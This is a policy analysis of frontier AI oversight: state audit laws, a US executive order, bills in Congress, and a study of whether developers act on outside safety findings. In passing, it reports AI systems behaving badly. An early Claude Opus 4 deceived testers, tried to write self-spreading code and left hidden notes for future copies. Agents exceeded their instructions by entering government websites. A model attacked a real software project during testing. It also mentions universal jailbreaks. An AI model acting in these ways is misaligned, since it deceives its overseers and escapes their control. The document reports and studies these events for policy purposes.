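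The audit checks whether a company follows rules that it partly writes itself. The law requires a developer to describe how it uses outsiders to assess risks, but the description could be as loose as the promises in companies' current frameworks. An auditor could then find that a company had followed its framework even if no outsider had tested its latest model. The law firm Akerman compares SB 315 to US securities law, because both make companies disclose information and leave the public to judge it.

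Annual audits are also infrequent compared with model releases. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within about ten weeks in the autumn of 2026, so a company could release and replace several models between audits. Only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the law, and the fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. But an auditor's published criticism could cost a company more than the fine if customers or investors took it seriously, and an audit can examine practices that a test of one model would miss.

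California and New York require disclosure but not an audit. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), their laws and parts of the EU's AI Act generally require developers to assess their own risks and publish what they do about them. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. The California State Senate page on the bill cites a state working group's principle of "trust, but verify". However, Akerman says neither state yet has a clear way to verify that a developer follows its own framework.

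California's legislature had tried to go further in 2024, when it passed SB 1047. The bill would have required outside audits of developers' safeguards and prohibited the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but wanted the rules to be guided by firmer evidence of what AI systems could do.

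### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs federal national security agencies to design a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities, which developers can choose to take before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

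A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government also helps choose those partners. The 30 days therefore end when the partners get the model, which may be some time before the public does. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

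The White House had first proposed 90 days but shortened the period because of concerns about American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. Thirty days is still about twice as long as the 10 business days METR had for Claude Opus 5.5, and government testers can use classified knowledge of how attackers work. But the order's test covers only hacking, so a model that helped people make biological weapons could fall below its threshold if it were bad at hacking.

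The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also warns that major developers might decline to take part, that the government might define covered models too narrowly, or that the review might be too short to find the risks. It adds that storing sensitive details of many models in government systems could attract attackers.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, objects mainly to the NSA director both setting the standard and deciding whether a model meets it. No outsider with the necessary skill is in a position to catch a mistake. The federation also complains that the government has published no criteria for choosing trusted partners, and wants NIST to write them. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests while government agencies keep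 the final decision.

Two of the suggested centres are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Teams from both universities competed in DARPA's speech tests decades ago, but here their centres would review the evaluation. The federation argues that such centres have no stake in the result because they do not rely on AI companies for money. They do rely on government contracts, mostly with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the agency whose work they reviewed. Their review would still be useful because someone outside the NSA would at least see how it had measured the models.

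Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government showed that it could act against a model without a licensing law. The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter telling it to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic could comply only by shutting the models off for everyone, which it did. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), the government did not publish the letter, and Anthropic described it as an export control measure. The letter came about a week after Fable 5 had been released to customers.

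On 3 December 2026, the leaders of the administration's AI task force and company executives agreed that developers would hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. The companies were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, 2026). The accord behind the deadline is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026).

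### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have put forward three main proposals that would go further. All would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, describe the differences:

| Proposal | Who would evaluate models? | How could the government stop a release? | Stage in early December 2026 |
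|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | By blocking a dangerous model, though the bill sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill from Representative Lori Trahan |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | By refusing the approval that each advanced model would need | Bill from Senator Adam Schiff |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | By blocking a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Discussion draft from three representatives |

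The MONITOR Act is the closest to drug law, because an advanced model could not go on sale until the regulator had approved it. Schiff's office announced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Independent verification organisations would test the model, and the regulator would decide whether to approve it. Drug law also separates testing from approval, but drug companies largely test their own products. The verification organisations' independence would depend heavily on who chose and paid them, since outside evaluators today mostly work on terms set by developers.

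The SAFE AI Act would remove that dependence by putting government employees inside the companies, in a role more like that of nuclear inspectors. They would test models before internal use as well as before release, which none of the state laws requires. Testing before internal use would have covered the unreleased model that took part in the break-in at Hugging Face, although a test might still have missed the danger. Under the draft, CAISI, the government body that already tests some models, could also limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow and require human oversight of the company's research. The government would have to compete with the companies to recruit enough skilled evaluators.

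The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, co-authored the original version, from July 2026, but has not formally joined the new one. His office published supporters' argument that the first version would spare small companies because it applied only to developers that spent heavily on AI research.

A more drastic bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment. It would also permanently ban artificial superintelligence, with prison sentences of up to 20 years for some violations. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

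### Arguments over approval before release

Supporters of approval argue that voluntary schemes are weak because the companies most in need of a check can refuse it. Schiff (2026) argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* that only a law can make every company accept independent monitors. Representative Sara Jacobs, a sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) that "no industry gets to police itself". Celeste Maloy, the draft's Republican sponsor, wants companies to show they have done due diligence before their systems are widely used.

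A rule that applied to everyone would also weaken Anthropic's argument against pausing alone. If no competitor could release a dangerous model in the United States, a careful company would lose less by holding one back. The rule would have less effect on developers abroad, especially those that publish their weights, because a country can ban the sale of a model more easily than it can stop people from downloading it.

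Opponents can reply that no regulator knows how serious a flaw must be to justify blocking a model. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows the danger of setting that threshold too low. According to Cyber Daily, Anthropic said it understood that the government had seen only one potential jailbreak, and that the company itself had received only "verbal evidence" of it. LBC (2026) reported that Anthropic told customers the same standard, applied across the industry, "would essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but a rule that blocked any model after one successful jailbreak would stop most releases.

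The same episode is also an argument for a law with clear procedures. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute could require the government to give reasons, let the developer reply and set a deadline for the decision. The June order is not known to have done any of these. In October, though, Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a leaked draft bill Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers would arguably make it harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is under current law.

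Delaying a release also has drawbacks. Critics of the FDA have long argued that patients die while they wait for useful drugs. A model that can find security flaws can help people repair them, so holding it back could leave systems exposed for longer. Executive Order 14409 is meant to reduce this problem by giving trusted partners early access, and a licensing law could do the same. The argument against delay is strongest when minor updates face long reviews, and weaker when a model has a dangerous new ability, especially if the developer plans to publish the weights.

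Approval before release would also do little about harm during internal use. Drug law addresses the equivalent problem by requiring permission before the first human trial and again before sale. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use follow the same logic, but they could slow a company's research as well as its products. A developer may use dozens of checkpoints in its own work, so a workable rule would have to specify which ones need testing.

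Eleven AI bills left committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Any that do not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed the Act in its first month back, embedded government evaluators would probably not begin work until the summer of 2028, some months after the Illinois audit requirement takes effect.

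## What companies do with outside findings

Until a law of this kind takes effect in the United States, developers mostly decide for themselves what to do about the faults that outsiders find. In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues looked for public evidence that companies had acted on serious findings. They found none for most findings.

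### How the study counted

Casper and colleagues collected 449 reports on frontier models that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. They divided them into 1,120 distinct findings. Many findings in such reports, like an estimate of how long a task a model can complete, call for no reaction.

They classified 211 findings, or 19 percent, as adverse and relevant to safety. Each was based on empirical evidence about an identifiable model or developer, and described something that might be a credible hazard under the developers' own published safety frameworks, so a company can't easily claim it never recognised the risk. But the frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic harm, so a finding of unequal error rates, like the one in *Gender Shades*, probably would not have counted.

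Of the 211 findings, 179 also met criteria for significant risk that the researchers had set in advance. For each, they looked for a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. A mitigation counted only if it was proportionate to the risk and the company had publicly documented it and explicitly credited the finding. They found no such mitigation for 154 of the 179, or 86.0 percent.

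The Belfer Center study also found some government policy response on record for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

In spring 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeated the model's safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied (Digital Watch, *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*). The institute's experts developed it in six hours (The Decoder, *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*). OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking whether the final version worked.

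This finding is adverse, concerns a named model and comes from a government body. OpenAI's framework covers hacking, and a method that works on every request would plausibly meet any sensible criterion for significant risk. The update is a specific mitigation, but under the study's definition it counts as a response only if OpenAI said publicly that it was responding to the institute's finding. It is also hard to call the update proportionate when nobody outside OpenAI could confirm that it stopped the method from working. Researchers could reasonably disagree about whether to record a response here, and Casper and colleagues may have treated the case differently.

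### What a missing response can mean

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that they could judge only from available information, so their study does not show that companies ignored 86 percent of serious findings. They conclude that there is "limited public evidence" of consistent responses that outsiders can attribute and verify.

A company may fix a fault without telling anyone, or announce a new safeguard without saying who exposed the weakness in the old one. Uncredited responses like these could explain a large part of the 86 percent. If companies had responded this way to 65 of the 154 findings (42 percent), they would have acted on just over half of the 179. That is possible, but outsiders cannot check it.

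Confidentiality also affects which findings become public. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outsiders who tested GPT-5 before release worked under non-disclosure agreements and needed OpenAI's approval to publish. They could publish freely only about tests they ran independently on the released model. If a tester reports a fault privately and the developer repairs it before release, the finding may never be published, so the study could miss some of the most successful outside tests. But a developer with a right of approval could also keep an unrepaired fault out of the public record, so the bias could run in either direction.

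Many reports also come too late to change a release. Of METR's 15 evaluation reports since March 2023, seven appeared on the day the developer released or announced the model, and eight appeared later. The report on GPT-4o, for example, came out in August 2024, about three months after the model. METR sometimes shared its results with the developer before publishing them, but other researchers and the public had not seen them. A developer that learns of a fault after release may reasonably put its effort into the next model, and is then unlikely to credit an evaluator of the old one.

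A company may simply think a finding is wrong. In May 2026, six months before the study, OpenAI argued that an agent's results depend heavily on the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and keeps track of its work. It wanted evaluators to state exactly which claim their test was meant to examine. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, agree that outside results can be weak, but they blame limited access, limited information and lack of time. Developers control all three before release, so they have little basis for dismissing a finding on those grounds. A company that disagrees can publish its reasons, but the study would still record no response because it counts only mitigations. That seems too strict when the finding really is mistaken.

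Another explanation, from Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that companies rarely make structured claims about risk that someone could cleanly verify or disprove. Without such claims, an outside finding contradicts nothing specific the company has said, and the company can leave it unanswered without breaking a promise.

Casper is also a co-author of *Frontier AI Auditing* and favours stronger outside checks. The criteria for significant risk were set in advance, which limited how far that preference could shape the count, but judging whether a response was proportionate still takes some discretion. The study is less than three weeks old, and no developer is known to have replied to it.

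The missing records are a problem even if companies have quietly fixed most of the faults. Customers deciding whether to rely on a model, and regulators deciding whether voluntary testing is enough, need to know which faults remain. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, repairing faults and verifying the repairs, modelled on those in industries such as drugs and transport. The GPT-5.5 case is a good argument for verification, since OpenAI had made a repair and the institute still could not say whether it worked.

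### Models that changed after outside tests

The essay *Why AI Evaluation Regimes are bad* makes a stronger claim than the study. Its author believes that outside evaluation has never led to a model being "blocked, postponed or constrained before deployment". But developers have described several changes that they made after outsiders tested a model or its safeguards:

| Model | Outside testers | Date | Change | Who reports the link |
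|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | More than 50 invited experts | August 2022 to March 2023 | Extra training to refuse requests about making dangerous chemicals | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 4 | Apollo Research | Before release in May 2025 | Further training after an early version proved deceptive | Anthropic, which says it had seen the problem too |
| ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | UK AI Security Institute | May to August 2025 | Stronger safeguards against biological misuse | OpenAI |
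| Claude models | US and British government institutes | Reported in September 2025 | Redesigned safeguards after a universal jailbreak | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5 | UK AI Security Institute | Spring 2026 | Updated safeguards against hacking | The institute, which could not verify the final version |

Apollo placed an early version of Claude Opus 4 in invented situations where deceiving people would help it reach its goal. The model deceived them so often that Apollo advised Anthropic against releasing that version or even using it internally. In some tests it tried to write self-spreading code or left hidden notes for future copies of itself.

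Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. It said its own staff had seen similar behaviour, traced much of it to the model's readiness to obey harmful instructions, and largely fixed it in later training. The advice concerned only the early version, so Anthropic did not go against it. But the card had no Apollo results for the released version, so readers had to rely on Anthropic's word that the fix had worked. Anthropic also already knew about the problem, so it might have made the same changes without Apollo's tests.

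The British institute's role is clearer for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use a web browser and carry out tasks for the user. The institute attacked prototypes of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened them, and the institute attacked again. According to OpenAI, the two teams met about once a week from May 2025 until the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. The testers also knew how the safeguards worked, which helped them design attacks. They had far longer than the 10 business days METR had for Claude Opus 5.5, and could check whether each fix worked before release.

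Outside findings can also lead to quick fixes after a release. CAISI, the US institute, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of the computer systems the agent was using. The attack worked about half the time. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

In four of the five cases in the table, the evidence that outsiders caused the change comes from the developer, which benefits from looking responsive. The accounts are still fairly credible, because some describe the weakness and the repair in detail, and government testers would have little reason to leave a false account of their work uncorrected. But the accounts do not show how well the repairs worked or how many other findings the companies did not act on.

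Most of the changes were to safeguards, which a company can alter without retraining the model or missing a launch date. None of the five is a documented case of an outside finding delaying a release. The changes show that the essay is wrong that outsiders have never constrained a model, but these cases do not contradict its claim about postponement. OpenAI did limit the first release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request, but that is different from delaying a release to fix a fault that a tester reported.

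### Releases that went ahead

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 although the British institute had not been able to verify its final safeguards. In the system card, OpenAI calls them its "strongest set of safeguards to date" and says it collected feedback from nearly 200 early partners. That may well be true, but a company's strongest safeguards can still have a serious flaw. If the check had been binding, OpenAI would have had to correct the configuration and wait for another test before releasing the model.

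Callahan (2026) makes a similar complaint about GPT-5.6 in *Every Agent Built on GPT-5.6*, an article on the trade site Forkast, objecting that OpenAI released the model "anyway" after two unfavourable results. The British institute had found universal jailbreaks that let the model develop attacks on software by itself, and the evaluator Irregular had confirmed that it could find unknown flaws in real systems. The article omits the fixes that OpenAI reported, which makes the decision look more reckless than it was. A model that can find software flaws may be safe to release if its safeguards reliably stop criminals from using that skill, but the jailbreaks were evidence that GPT-5.6's safeguards did not yet do so.

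A developer can also avoid unfavourable findings by declining a test. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that the British institute would not get to test new models from either company. It was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. Such a refusal leaves the company no finding to answer, so it would not count against the company in a study like the Belfer Center's.

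Outsiders know even less about most Chinese developers. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, and only nine of those had the result available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The companies may have tested many more models privately. But with so few results published, outsiders could rarely tell whether a company had changed a model because of anyone's findings, including its own.

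### Delays that companies chose themselves

Companies delayed models in the autumn of 2026, mainly because of their own concerns. On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was delaying GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI wanted to ensure this did not lead to unauthorised behaviour. A week earlier the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions, for instance by entering government websites without permission (Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

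On 30 November, Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks for its newest model. Associated Press' *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) refers to a delay in training, while CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) refers to a delay in release. A company that delays only the release can keep using the model internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", a judgement Anthropic will make itself.

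Outside testing may have contributed indirectly to the slowdown in reinforcement learning. Cotra writes that both companies slowed it after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. In one of that summer's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during the British institute's test. The companies still decided for themselves when to stop and what conditions had to be met before they started again.

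The delays also weaken the argument that competition leaves no time for outside checks. Anthropic's six-week delay was three times as long as the time METR had to test Claude Opus 5.5, and would probably have been enough for the British institute to retest GPT-5.5's safeguards.
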